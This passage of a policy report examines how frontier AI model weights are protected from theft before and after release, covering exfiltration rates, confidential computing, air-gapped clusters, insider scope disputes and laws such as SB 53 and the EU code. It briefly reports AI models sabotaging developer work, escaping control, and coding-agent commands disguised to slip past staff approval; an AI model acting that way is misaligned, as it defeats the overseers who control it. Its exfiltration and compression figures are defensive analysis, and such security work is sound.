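| A criminal hacker | Hacking ability beyond that of Opus 4.8 | Well under half |
| An intelligence agency | The blocked subjects, and any secrecy | Very little |

The figure for businesses is the best supported, because Fable 5's filters trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. That rate would be misleading if applied to a hacker, whose sessions would be among those that trigger the filters.

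The figure for rival developers is the most uncertain. It is higher if they can distil the model cheaply and lower if the new defences work. Chinese developers depend on fraudulent accounts for their current access, so the figure could fall quickly if Anthropic became much better at detecting those accounts. Z.ai found that paying for a model can give access to its ordinary coding skills but almost none to its hacking skills.

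The groups most likely to attempt a break-in, states and serious criminals, are therefore the ones for whom the API is the poorest substitute.

### Release puts the weights in more places

A developer with many customers needs to run many copies of a model, in addition to those it made during training. Releasing the model puts its weights in more data centers, often ones owned by other companies, for as long as customers use the model.

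According to Anthropic's February risk report, customers could use Opus 4.6 directly from Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic offered its older models through the same four channels, including some still capable enough to need its stronger protections. It had also trained special versions for US national security agencies. These versions refused fewer requests and ran on Amazon's cloud for secret and top secret work, and Anthropic did not monitor how the agencies used them. Those networks are probably better isolated than an ordinary data centre, but each version is another set of weights to guard.

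Models can stay in service after better ones appear. Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's best model in February 2026, and Z.ai was still sending it requests that summer, after Anthropic had released Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The weights of Opus 4.6 therefore needed protection throughout that time.

A simple calculation shows how time and extra sites add up. Assume that each company that hosts a model has a 0.1% chance of losing a copy in any month:

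| | Hosting companies | Months | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 1 | 2 | 0.2% |
| After release | 4 | 12 | 4.7% |

The true monthly risk before release could be higher, because staff are still moving checkpoints and setting up controls. It would have to be more than 20 times as high for the two totals to be equal. However, a theft in the tenth month after release would usually do less damage than one before release.

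Limiting who can use Mythos 5 doesn't limit how many machines hold its weights. Anthropic can vet every organisation that uses it, but every machine that serves Fable 5 to the public has to load the same weights. If Anthropic offers Fable 5 through as many clouds as Opus 4.6, Mythos 5's weights will be on just as many clouds.

### Did Anthropic's security standard cover cloud companies' staff?

Some people at a cloud company can physically reach the machines that hold a customer's weights. In November 2025, this led to a public argument about whether Anthropic was keeping its promises. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets precautions for increasingly powerful models, models at a level called ASL-3 should be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", including attempts by corporate espionage teams.

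Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that this must include such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. His reasoning was:

1. Claude is available in many regions of these companies' clouds, so its weights are probably in many of their ordinary data centres.
2. If a senior executive approved it, a team at one of the companies could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines, for instance by altering access logs or redirecting a new copy of the model to a different machine.
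3. A competent team with that access could read the weights out of a machine's memory without much difficulty.
4. Anthropic was therefore not protected against a kind of attacker that its policy covered.

Habryka supported the third step by citing Anthropic's own paper on protecting models while they run. He wrote that most of the measures it recommended were not yet standard in data centres. He complained that Anthropic's policy promised more than the company was doing, though he didn't think the company was being especially reckless.

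Jason Clinton, by then Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections applied without exception to every cloud the company used. He would not discuss particular partners. He later told Habryka that a change to the policy in May 2025 dealt with the concern. According to Anthropic's record of changes, that revision excluded all "sophisticated insiders" from the threats the standard covers. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

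The argument then depended on who counts as an insider. Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, thought the word naturally covered people with authorised access at partner companies, and that the attack Habryka described was outside the policy's scope. He also doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft. Habryka said everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated Anthropic's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, rather than the 50 to 100 he had expected. Karnofsky didn't believe that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to weights.

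Karnofsky later narrowed his definition. He said he expected Anthropic to be protected against cloud employees who could reach the machines but weren't authorised to access the weights, and he had the impression that it was. The remaining disagreement was technical. Another commenter pointed out that Amazon had designed its Nitro servers so that even its most privileged staff can't read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. Habryka answered that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long history of defeating such protections.

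Habryka was right that the wording was unclear, and Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification or revision. Habryka's case that the weights were in danger is weaker. A cloud company caught stealing from a customer would risk its whole business, and Habryka himself estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three would think an attempt worthwhile within a year. A foreign intelligence service that recruited a data centre technician would have much less to lose. Anthropic's standard excludes state operations aimed specifically at the company, whichever definition of "insider" is correct.

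Anthropic's risk report, published three months later, kept the exclusion. It defined sophisticated insiders as those who have persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. Under that definition, it is still unclear whether a technician at one of Google's data centres is an insider.

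## Which protections suit a model that is not yet released?

Before release, a developer can use protections that would make a public service unworkable, such as running the model on a cluster with no internet connection and a very low limit on outgoing data. No customers depend on the model yet, so these restrictions inconvenience only the developer's own staff. Other protections are harder to use before release, because researchers keep changing the model and need many kinds of access to it.

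| Measure | Whom it mainly stops | Main cost to researchers | Easier before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few central copies | Outsiders looking for a poorly guarded copy | Less choice of where to run experiments | Yes |
| Deletion of old checkpoints | Anyone who gets into the storage | No way back to a deleted version | No |
| Approval by two people | A lone insider, or a thief with one stolen login | Waiting for a colleague | Not clearly |
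| Narrow interfaces to the weights | Insiders, and intruders with staff logins | Slower and less flexible experiments | No |
| Encryption while the model runs | Hackers and technicians who control the host machine | Fewer suitable chips and more complicated software | Partly |
| Limits on outgoing data | Anyone copying weights over a network | Slow transfers between sites | Yes |
| Isolated clusters | Remote attackers | No internet, and work in secure rooms | Yes |
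| Access in stages | Thieves with ordinary staff logins | A longer wait for most staff | Yes |
| Secrecy about the model | Spies and rivals choosing a target | Less help from other teams | Yes, for facts that a release reveals |

### Keeping weights in few places

Reinforcement learning can put hundreds of copies of a model on one cluster, so a developer can limit the number of places that hold weights more easily than the number of copies. Anthropic described several such controls in its February risk report. Its cloud systems prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter. Only approved company devices can log in to systems that contain weights. Those systems also reject sensitive operations requested from an unapproved network, even if the login is genuine.

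A thief who has only a stolen password would therefore also need to use one of Anthropic's devices and networks. That should stop many criminals, but an intruder who has taken over an approved laptop has already passed two of the three barriers.

These rules are easier to follow before release, when the weights only need to be where the developer trains, tests and uses the model. But the rules also prevent researchers from starting an experiment on whatever spare GPUs they find.

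Deleting old checkpoints reduces what an intruder can find. A developer could give each checkpoint an expiry date and make staff justify keeping it longer. If each checkpoint also has its own encryption key, destroying that key makes every encrypted copy of the checkpoint unreadable, including forgotten backups.

Deleting saved versions of a model is harder before release because the developer may still need one to undo some training, as Anthropic did with three days of Mythos Preview's training. After choosing a final version, the developer needs most of the others only for research. Helpful-only models and copies trained to misbehave should probably have the earliest expiry dates, since they are dangerous and only a few people use them.

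### Approval by two people

Requiring two people to open the weights together is one of the cheaper defences against insiders. Anthropic had such a rule by May 2025. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft of requirements for reaching RAND's highest security level, would make the rule stricter by requiring at least one of the two to be a specially vetted "custodian". The developer could enforce the two-person rule by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person's part works without the other's.

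Requiring a second person's approval can greatly reduce the chance that an attacker reaches the weights. In the earlier example, 20 accounts had access and each had a 0.1% chance of being compromised, so the chance of at least one break-in was about 2%. If an attacker needs two of those accounts, the chance falls to about 0.02%. This again assumes that break-ins are independent, and also that the second person would refuse a bad request.

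People who approve many harmless requests may stop reading them carefully. Anthropic has seen this with its coding agents, whose commands often need staff approval before they run. The company found this check weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant, probably because staff almost never see a malicious one. Approving access to weights is a more serious decision, but reviewers could become careless about it too if researchers request it every day. Requests are probably more frequent before release, since researchers are still training and comparing versions.

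### Letting researchers use weights they can't copy

Most researchers need to use the weights, for example to run the model, train it further or examine its internal activity, but they don't need a copy they can take away. A narrow interface lets them perform only those operations and returns only the results.

Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping covered models, those a developer has decided need SL5 protection, in "Weight Enclaves". These are isolated groups of machines that run only code the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave. AI models could write and run their own experiments in confined environments outside the enclave.

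Such an interface makes it harder to copy the weights, because an insider, or an intruder who has taken over a researcher's account, would have to get a malicious program through testing and signing. It also slows research. Someone studying why a model behaves strangely may want to try 20 small changes to a program in an afternoon, and each change would need approval.

This protection suits a public service better than an unreleased model, because a public service can run the same approved program for weeks. Before release, developers could approve a set of common operations in advance and review only new ones. That would cover routine tests but not the most original research.

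Anthropic noted in April that staff occasionally gave Mythos Preview "relatively sensitive internal access", which increased the risk of exposing sensitive data. If researchers have to use a particular interface, their agents therefore have to use it too.

### Encryption while the model runs

Developers can easily encrypt weights in storage, but a chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them. On an ordinary machine, someone who controls the host computer may be able to read them at that point. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this, in roughly these steps:

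1. The AI chip proves its identity with a key that its manufacturer built in, and sends a signed record of the software it started with.
2. The developer's system checks the record and sends the encrypted weights, which only that chip can decrypt.
3. The chip blocks the host computer from the relevant memory before it decrypts anything.
4. The chip encrypts its results before the host can read them, and encrypts what it sends to other chips.

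This should stop a hacker who has taken over the host and make theft much harder for a data centre technician. It would therefore help with the dispute over whether cloud companies' staff could read Claude's weights.

Current chips do only part of this. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area of the host's main processor to isolate their memory, and that commercial designs aren't built to resist physical attacks. An attacker might also combine permitted operations to leak weights. Possible remedies are to have the chip accept operations only in an approved order, or to merge them into larger programs that the developer has checked as a whole.

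Developers can't add these features to chips they already own, so they have to persuade manufacturers to include them years in advance, before the design is final. In February 2026 Anthropic considered studying whether it could use confidential computing throughout model research and development, according to *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety plans. By April it had chosen two projects, a prototype of a highly secure research environment and a way to verify which weights had produced an output.

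An unreleased model is easier to protect in one way, because its developer can restrict it to the few clusters with the best chips. But training changes more often than a public service and involves more communication between chips, so more of the system needs checking.

### How long would it take to copy the weights?

A limit on outgoing data can prevent theft over a network even if an intruder has got past everything else. The time needed to send out a file is its size in bits divided by the speed limit. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second, sending them out would take about 4.4 hours. At 1 megabit (a million bits) a second, it would take about 185 days.

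| Limit on outgoing data | 2 terabytes | A file a quarter of the size | A file a sixteenth of the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 11 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 19 days | 4.6 days | 28 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days | 12 days |

A thief would send the smallest copy that still worked well, so developers have to allow for compression when they set upload limits. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 makes the file a quarter of the size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports that a thief could shrink weights by 16 to 100 times with little loss. At 1 megabit a second, a 2-terabyte model would take 185 days to send, but if it were compressed 100 times, to 20 gigabytes, it would take less than two days. To make the compressed copy take 185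 days, the developer would have to lower the limit to 10 kilobits a second.

A slow transfer also gives the developer more time to notice it. If monitoring has a 5% chance each day of detecting the theft, the chance of detecting it is about 91% over 46 days but only 46% over 12 days. Anthropic limits outgoing data partly for this reason, though it doesn't publish the speeds it allows.

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit on how fast data can leave, so that an intruder who controls the software can't raise it. They don't specify a speed, because it depends on the size of the model and the attackers a developer expects. The limit must apply to the combined traffic through all exits, or a thief could send a different part of the file through each. It doesn't stop someone from physically removing a drive.

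### Why a public service needs a much higher limit

An isolated training cluster can run under a low limit on outgoing data because it mostly needs to send out only short results. Training data comes in, and the chips exchange huge amounts of data with each other inside the cluster. A public service needs a higher limit because it has to send out every answer.

Suppose each token takes 4 bytes and each answer appears at 50 tokens a second. Each answer then needs 1,600 bits a second, so a limit of 1 megabit a second on outgoing data allows 625 answers at once. That might be enough for a research team. A service producing a million answers at once would need 1.6 gigabits a second, and a thief who could use all of that capacity could send out 2 terabytes in less than three hours.

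Internal use can remove much of this advantage. If a developer's staff ran 100,000 agents at once and all the agents' text left the cluster, that text would take up 160 megabits a second. At that rate, the same 2 terabytes could leave in 28 hours. Developers who want both heavy internal use and a low limit have to send less data out of the cluster. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning from its answers and combining results before sending them. A powerful model could also send only a plan for an experiment, for weaker models outside the cluster to carry out.

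### Isolated clusters and the SL5 standard

An isolated, or air-gapped, cluster has no connection to outside networks. Remote hackers can't log in directly, so an attacker needs an insider, tampered equipment or a way into the building.

The SL5 draft, dated March 2026, describes such a system in more detail than most developers have published about their own. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that has worked with AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The draft's 43 controls cover only measures that take years to prepare. A complete standard would add most controls from existing high-security government systems.

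The proposed design has two layers. Staff would develop and use models on an isolated network, which could include several sites joined by encrypted links. At each end of a link, data would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device would not expose the data. The weights would stay in enclaves within this network, and each enclave would be in a single building.

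The rooms would follow parts of the US government's standard for rooms holding sensitive intelligence. They would have continuous walls, interlocking doors and shielding against radio signals, but no wireless devices and normally no windows. Everyone would have one of five sensitivity levels, with stricter background checks and monitoring at each higher level. Only people at the highest level could enter without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present.

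These rules would make some current ways of training much harder. Enclaves could not connect directly to each other, so any transfer above the data limit would have to be made on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that reinforcement learning could run across several sites that exchange updates by drive once a day, whereas the training machine in Yao and He's experiment sent out new weights about 64 times a day. A developer that trains across distant data centres might have to move the whole run into a single one.

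Isolation also doesn't make incoming data safe. Training text or code from outside could contain material designed to corrupt a model or make it misbehave later. The draft would hold all outside data in a separate area until it passed screening, but by its own account, nobody can yet reliably detect such material when a sophisticated attacker has made it.

They are also unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough. A company can't do everything a government does before granting a security clearance, and a state that can't get in over the internet has more reason to recruit an employee. Isolation is therefore much better protection against remote hacking than against spying as a whole.

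The public cannot reach any part of the proposed network. It suits a model that only staff use, such as Anthropic's Model 2, but a developer could not sell API access to a model while keeping all its weights inside the network. The main example is a company close to automating AI research, which would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling it.

### Access in stages

Giving staff access to a new model in stages limits how many people can misuse it or have their logins stolen while its developer is still learning what it can do. Suppose a model spends six weeks in internal use before release. If 1,000 people have access throughout, that is 6,000 person-weeks of access. If 20 people have access for two weeks, then 200 for two weeks, then all 1,000 for two weeks, the total is 2,440, or 59% less. If each account has the same small risk of theft each week, the expected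 number of stolen logins also falls by 59%. But most staff would wait four weeks for the model.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a single 24-hour review before wide internal use. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, when staff were using the model and Anthropic was monitoring it. Long tasks on connected systems are hard to test in a day. The institute therefore recommends releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and renewing permission repeatedly.

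It focuses on models that escape human control, but the same approach would limit theft. Each stage could add permissions as well as people. For example, the first users might only be able to send requests, and agents might get access to sensitive clusters only after the developer had shown that it could monitor those agents. Anthropic doesn't have that monitoring everywhere yet. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a goal of having central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027, and of using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

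Staged access works only before everyone has the model. A developer can withdraw access later, but staff who have built their work around the model will object more than staff who never had it.

### Keeping the model and its methods secret

A spy who doesn't know that a model exists can't set out to steal it. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had restricted who could know about some projects, a practice called "tenting". While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues cleared to know about it. Insiders told the newspaper the policy at first made work difficult for some teams.

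Compartmentalisation means dividing information so that each person knows only what their work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues made it the central principle of their scheme for protecting algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make AI systems better. Compartmentalisation reduces the number of places where an idea is written down and the number of people who know all of it.

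Ideas are harder to confine than files for several reasons:

- **They can be small.** A limit of 1 megabit a second would delay a 2-terabyte file for months, but a 10-kilobyte description of a training method would get through in less than a tenth of a second. A person could also memorise it.
- **They exist in many forms.** The same method may be in code, meeting notes, slides and several people's heads, and protecting the code doesn't protect the conversations.
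- **Many people need them.** Engineers can use a model without opening its weights, but they often can't improve a training method without understanding it.
- **People take them along when they leave.** A company can revoke a former employee's login, but it can't make them forget what they know.

The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even weak attackers could exploit human weaknesses. Employees may accidentally reveal too much at a conference or party, and network restrictions would not prevent that.

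A stolen method can be worth more than a stolen model to a thief who can train models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique for making language models more helpful by training them on people's preferences. Stealing it before it was published would not have given the thief a working model, but the thief could have used it to improve every model they trained afterwards.

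Some ideas can't stay secret after a model is released. Once a company sells a model that reasons at length before answering, for example, its competitors know that this approach works. Other ideas, such as a small improvement to the training process, may not be visible in the product and may stay secret for years. A developer therefore has to decide which kind of idea it is protecting before it imposes strict secrecy.

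The lower levels of protection for ideas cost little and resemble ordinary good practice. The third level adds formal classification of information and a programme to detect insider threats. The top two levels could require isolated offices, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these two levels to interfere with daily work more than equally strong protection for weights would, because they restrict what people can say to each other. A company could reasonably choose a high level for its weights and a lower one for its ideas.

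Compartmentalisation also has a safety drawback. If only a small group knows about a model, fewer people can notice that something is wrong with it or object to how the company plans to use it.

### How much would strict security slow research?

No developer appears to have published a figure for how much strict isolation slows research. The public disagreement is about whether isolation will be practical soon enough.

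In February 2026, Anthropic planned to consider imitating a highly secure research environment on a small scale, partly to learn how this would affect productivity. In May, it postponed the first results from mid-May to the end of September so that staff could first fix many ordinary weaknesses. It also said that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

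By October Anthropic was more positive about isolated environments. According to its roadmap, it had built prototypes and run work in them to measure the lost productivity, though it had not concentrated on the corresponding physical security. It planned to start running models in isolated environments "in the near future". It published no measurements, so outsiders can't tell whether the productivity loss was small or Anthropic had decided the isolation was worth it.

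Thiergart and colleagues are more optimistic about feasibility, provided preparations start now. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. They thank contributors including OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, but say the contributors don't necessarily agree with the whole draft.

Even if they are right, the protection may come too late for the models that need it most. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as early as the start of 2027, at least a year before the task force's target.

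In August 2026, many GPT-6 Astra jobs at OpenAI were delayed while they waited for better-isolated systems. This is the best public evidence of how much stronger isolation slows work, but the delay was partly due to moving in a hurry, so it is weak evidence of how fast people can work once the new systems are ready.

A company might hesitate to isolate a model because isolation slows its researchers. Suppose isolation makes them 20% less productive, so that six weeks of work takes seven and a half. Suppose also that a theft would eliminate the company's 12-week lead over its competitors. If the company cares only about its lead, isolation is worth the delay only if it reduces the chance of theft by at least 12.5 percentage points. With a 5% loss of productivity, the threshold is about 2.6 points.

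A company that considers only its own lead will tend to buy less security than the public would want, because it ignores the harm others would suffer if a thief used the model for cyberattacks or weapons.

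## What do laws and company policies require before release, and are they met?

None of the main laws and commitments on frontier AI sets a minimum level of security for an unreleased model. Developers have to protect the model's weights, or publish how they do it, but they mostly choose which attackers to defend against. The leading companies may well meet the aims they have chosen. They would probably not stop a determined state, and Anthropic has said as much about itself.

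### What "unreleased model weights" means

In July 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies promised to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". This meant limiting access to people whose jobs required it, running a programme to detect insider threats, and keeping the weights in a suitably secure environment. Meta signed less than five months after its LLaMA model leaked. The commitments covered only models more powerful than any already released, and the companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

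In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which repeated the 2023 wording about weights. The new signatories included Mistral, whose Miqu model had leaked that January, and Z.ai, then called Zhipu. The companies also promised not to "develop or deploy" a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

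"Unreleased model weights" is better read as weights that the developer has not published, including those of a model that customers use through an API. The phrase could also mean the weights of a model that has not launched yet, in which case the duty would end on launch day. But the White House wanted companies to release weights only when they intended to, and SB 53 uses a separate word, "deploy", for making a model available to others. If the first reading is right, Anthropic has to protect Fable 5's weights for as long as it keeps them private, and the law does not treat the period before launch differently.

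None of the three texts specifies which attackers a company must be able to stop. "External parties" could be anyone from a hobbyist to an intelligence agency. A company whose framework promised to stop only criminals could therefore obey SB 53 and still lose its weights to a government. The wording also covers only weights, so a company could lose a valuable training method without breaking this part of the law.

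### Internal use and theft under SB 53

Other parts of SB 53 apply more directly to the time before launch. A developer's framework must explain how the company reviews risks before deploying a model or using it extensively internally, and how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use. The company must also regularly send summaries of its assessments of those catastrophic risks to California's Office of Emergency Services.

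The public doesn't see these summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish their assessments of internal models, but amendments in September 2025 replaced publication with confidential reporting. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for Anthropic or OpenAI.

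SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill. But a theft of weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer that discovered a spy had copied its unreleased model would not have to report the theft under this provision unless someone was hurt or killed as a result. Even if the thief later used the model in an attack that killed people, the developer might never learn that its model was involved.

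Anthropic has since supported a broader definition. Its June policy proposal (Anthropic, 2026) counts "unauthorized exfiltration of a covered model's weights" as a critical incident even if no one is hurt. Under such a rule, a government would learn of a theft while it could still warn potential victims, but only if the developer noticed the theft.

Anthropic has met SB 53's requirement to publish a framework covering how it protects weights and responds to incidents. Outsiders can't easily check whether a company follows its framework, and California doesn't require an independent audit.

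### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Under the version the legislature passed in June 2025, stolen weights could be a reportable incident before anyone was harmed. Lawmakers have since rewritten the act to follow SB 53 closely, so a theft probably now has to cause death or injury before the 72 hours begin.

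Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Audits could improve weight security more than another publication requirement would, since an auditor may be able to check whether the controls in a company's framework exist. But if auditors only check whether a company keeps its own promises, a company that promises little will pass easily.

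The European Union's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice from July 2025, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Of all these texts, the code is the clearest about how long protection must last. Signatories must protect a model throughout its life, until they publish its weights or securely delete them. They can stop earlier if anyone can download a better model, which makes sense because a thief would then gain little from the stolen one.

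The code also requires each signatory to state which attackers its security should stop. The list must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, but the company decides which others to include. A March 2025 draft set RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final version left that out. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days.

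| Text | Status | Whom the company must stop | Reporting a theft of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Voluntary, July 2023 | Not specified, though insiders are included | No duty |
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary, May 2024 | Not specified, though insiders are included | No duty |
| California's SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | Whoever the company's own framework covers | Within 15 days, if the theft causes death or injury |
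| New York's RAISE Act | Law, from January 2027 | Probably whoever the company's own framework covers | Within 72 hours, probably on the same condition |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, July 2025 | Insiders, non-state attackers and anyone else the company expects | Within five days |

As written, the EU's rules seem stronger than the American ones, but they may not cover every unreleased model. The AI Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market. It is less clear whether the Act covers a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company uses itself and doesn't plan to sell.

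### When do the companies' own duties begin?

Most of the detail is in the companies' own policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies and lists measures to keep unauthorised people away from model weights as a shared element. In the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the main security duty begins when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, whether or not the company plans to release it.

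| Company | Policy | When the main security duty begins | What internal use adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | When a model could significantly help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | A public risk analysis within 30 days, if the model is much riskier than earlier ones |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | When a model is graded High, with stricter requirements during development if it is graded Critical | Safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use |
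| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | When a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels | A safety review before large-scale use, if the model could greatly speed up AI research |

In practice the duty begins a little later, because someone must first find out what the model can do. OpenAI tightened security for GPT-6 Astra before confirming the Critical rating, but only after several days of internal tests. A thief could steal a capable checkpoint before anyone has tested it.

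Anthropic's policy used to be stricter about timing. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safety and security measures, so it would have needed the security before the model existed. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's reason was that if one developer paused to improve its safety while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

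The difference between the two lists is large for weight security:

- **For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons**, Anthropic plans to keep its current ASL-3 protections, which are aimed at criminals and corporate spies. It expects these to meet its recommendation for the industry.
- **For models that could replace rare experts in developing new weapons of this kind**, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", but plans protections only "at least as strong" as ASL-3.
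- **For models that could automate AI research**, it also recommends about SL4, along with controls that would stop even its own chief executive from misusing the model. Its own plans are ambitious research projects on security and central records of all important AI development work.

The policy calls for protection against leading state hackers but doesn't unconditionally commit Anthropic to providing it. Anthropic already thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical or biological weapons, so the second recommendation concerns the present or near future.

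The threshold for automating AI research could also be crossed late. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. In July, Anthropic clarified that the second condition would not apply if AI were speeding up research a great deal but other factors were slowing it down by as much. That makes the condition a poor guide to when weights need more protection, though it may be a sensible way to detect runaway progress. A rival that stole the model would get a powerful research tool even if the industry's overall pace had not changed.

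Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that case. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. The first commitment suits the problem of theft, because a stolen model is worth most when nobody else has anything like it. But competitors are often only months behind, so Anthropic may rarely have the clear evidence that this commitment requires.

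Under Anthropic's policy, internal use of a model triggers only a duty to publish an analysis. The company has 30 days to do so after it determines that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. Staff began using Mythos Preview six weeks before its restricted release. With a gap that short, an analysis published on the last permitted day could appear after most of the period of internal use had passed. The policy also does not require Anthropic to protect the weights better when staff start using the model.

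OpenAI's framework has the strictest requirements for the most dangerous models. A Critical model needs adequate safeguards while the company is still developing it, and OpenAI did pause the work on Astra that fell short of its stricter security requirements. Google DeepMind recommends security levels on RAND's scale, with higher levels for models that could speed up AI research than for models that could help with hacking or weapons. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all allow themselves to do less if competitors don't take similar precautions.

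### Why Anthropic left insiders out

In May 2025, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 standard so that it no longer requires protection against sophisticated insiders or any insider whom a state has recruited or blackmailed. The company described this as a minor revision to a footnote. It reasoned that the danger from weapons came mainly from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past a model's refusals, was more likely to cause that than theft. It also reasoned that few employees could steal the weights. Anthropic argued that the danger from automated research came mainly from models sabotaging the company's work, which doesn't require theft.

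This argument is much weaker for an unreleased model. The public can't jailbreak a model it can't use, so theft may be the main way for large numbers of people to get it. A single insider can make a model available to everyone, as an employee of one of Mistral's early customers did by putting Miqu online.

### How close are OpenAI and Anthropic to these aims?

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level that should stop criminal groups and insiders. It cited two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters could not independently verify the report.

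Brianna Rosen, formerly of the White House National Security Council, has studied both companies' security and told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She considered that well below what they would need against a state as capable as China. She said they would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their supply chains and give fewer employees access to sensitive information (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). These measures could slow the development of their models. Rosen also wants the US government to give AI companies classified threat assessments and specialist help.

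Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA), thought the companies' spending on cybersecurity didn't match their warnings about AI. She said they could do much more and "should frankly be required to". She knows the scale well, since RAND thanked her, along with Jason Clinton of Anthropic, for contributing to its 2024 report.

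Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and objected that RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. This lack of access is a good reason to doubt the exact grade, because an outsider can't test how Anthropic approves access to weights or limits outgoing data, and could miss serious weaknesses as easily as good controls. Rosen's judgement supports the report, but she may have had to rely on similar evidence.

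The objection matters much less for the broader conclusion, most of which Anthropic had already conceded. According to Faisal, Anthropic said in its August risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. Sophisticated insiders were "out of scope" for its current safeguards, as were state attackers using new combinations of zero-day flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers and that it was investing heavily to do so.

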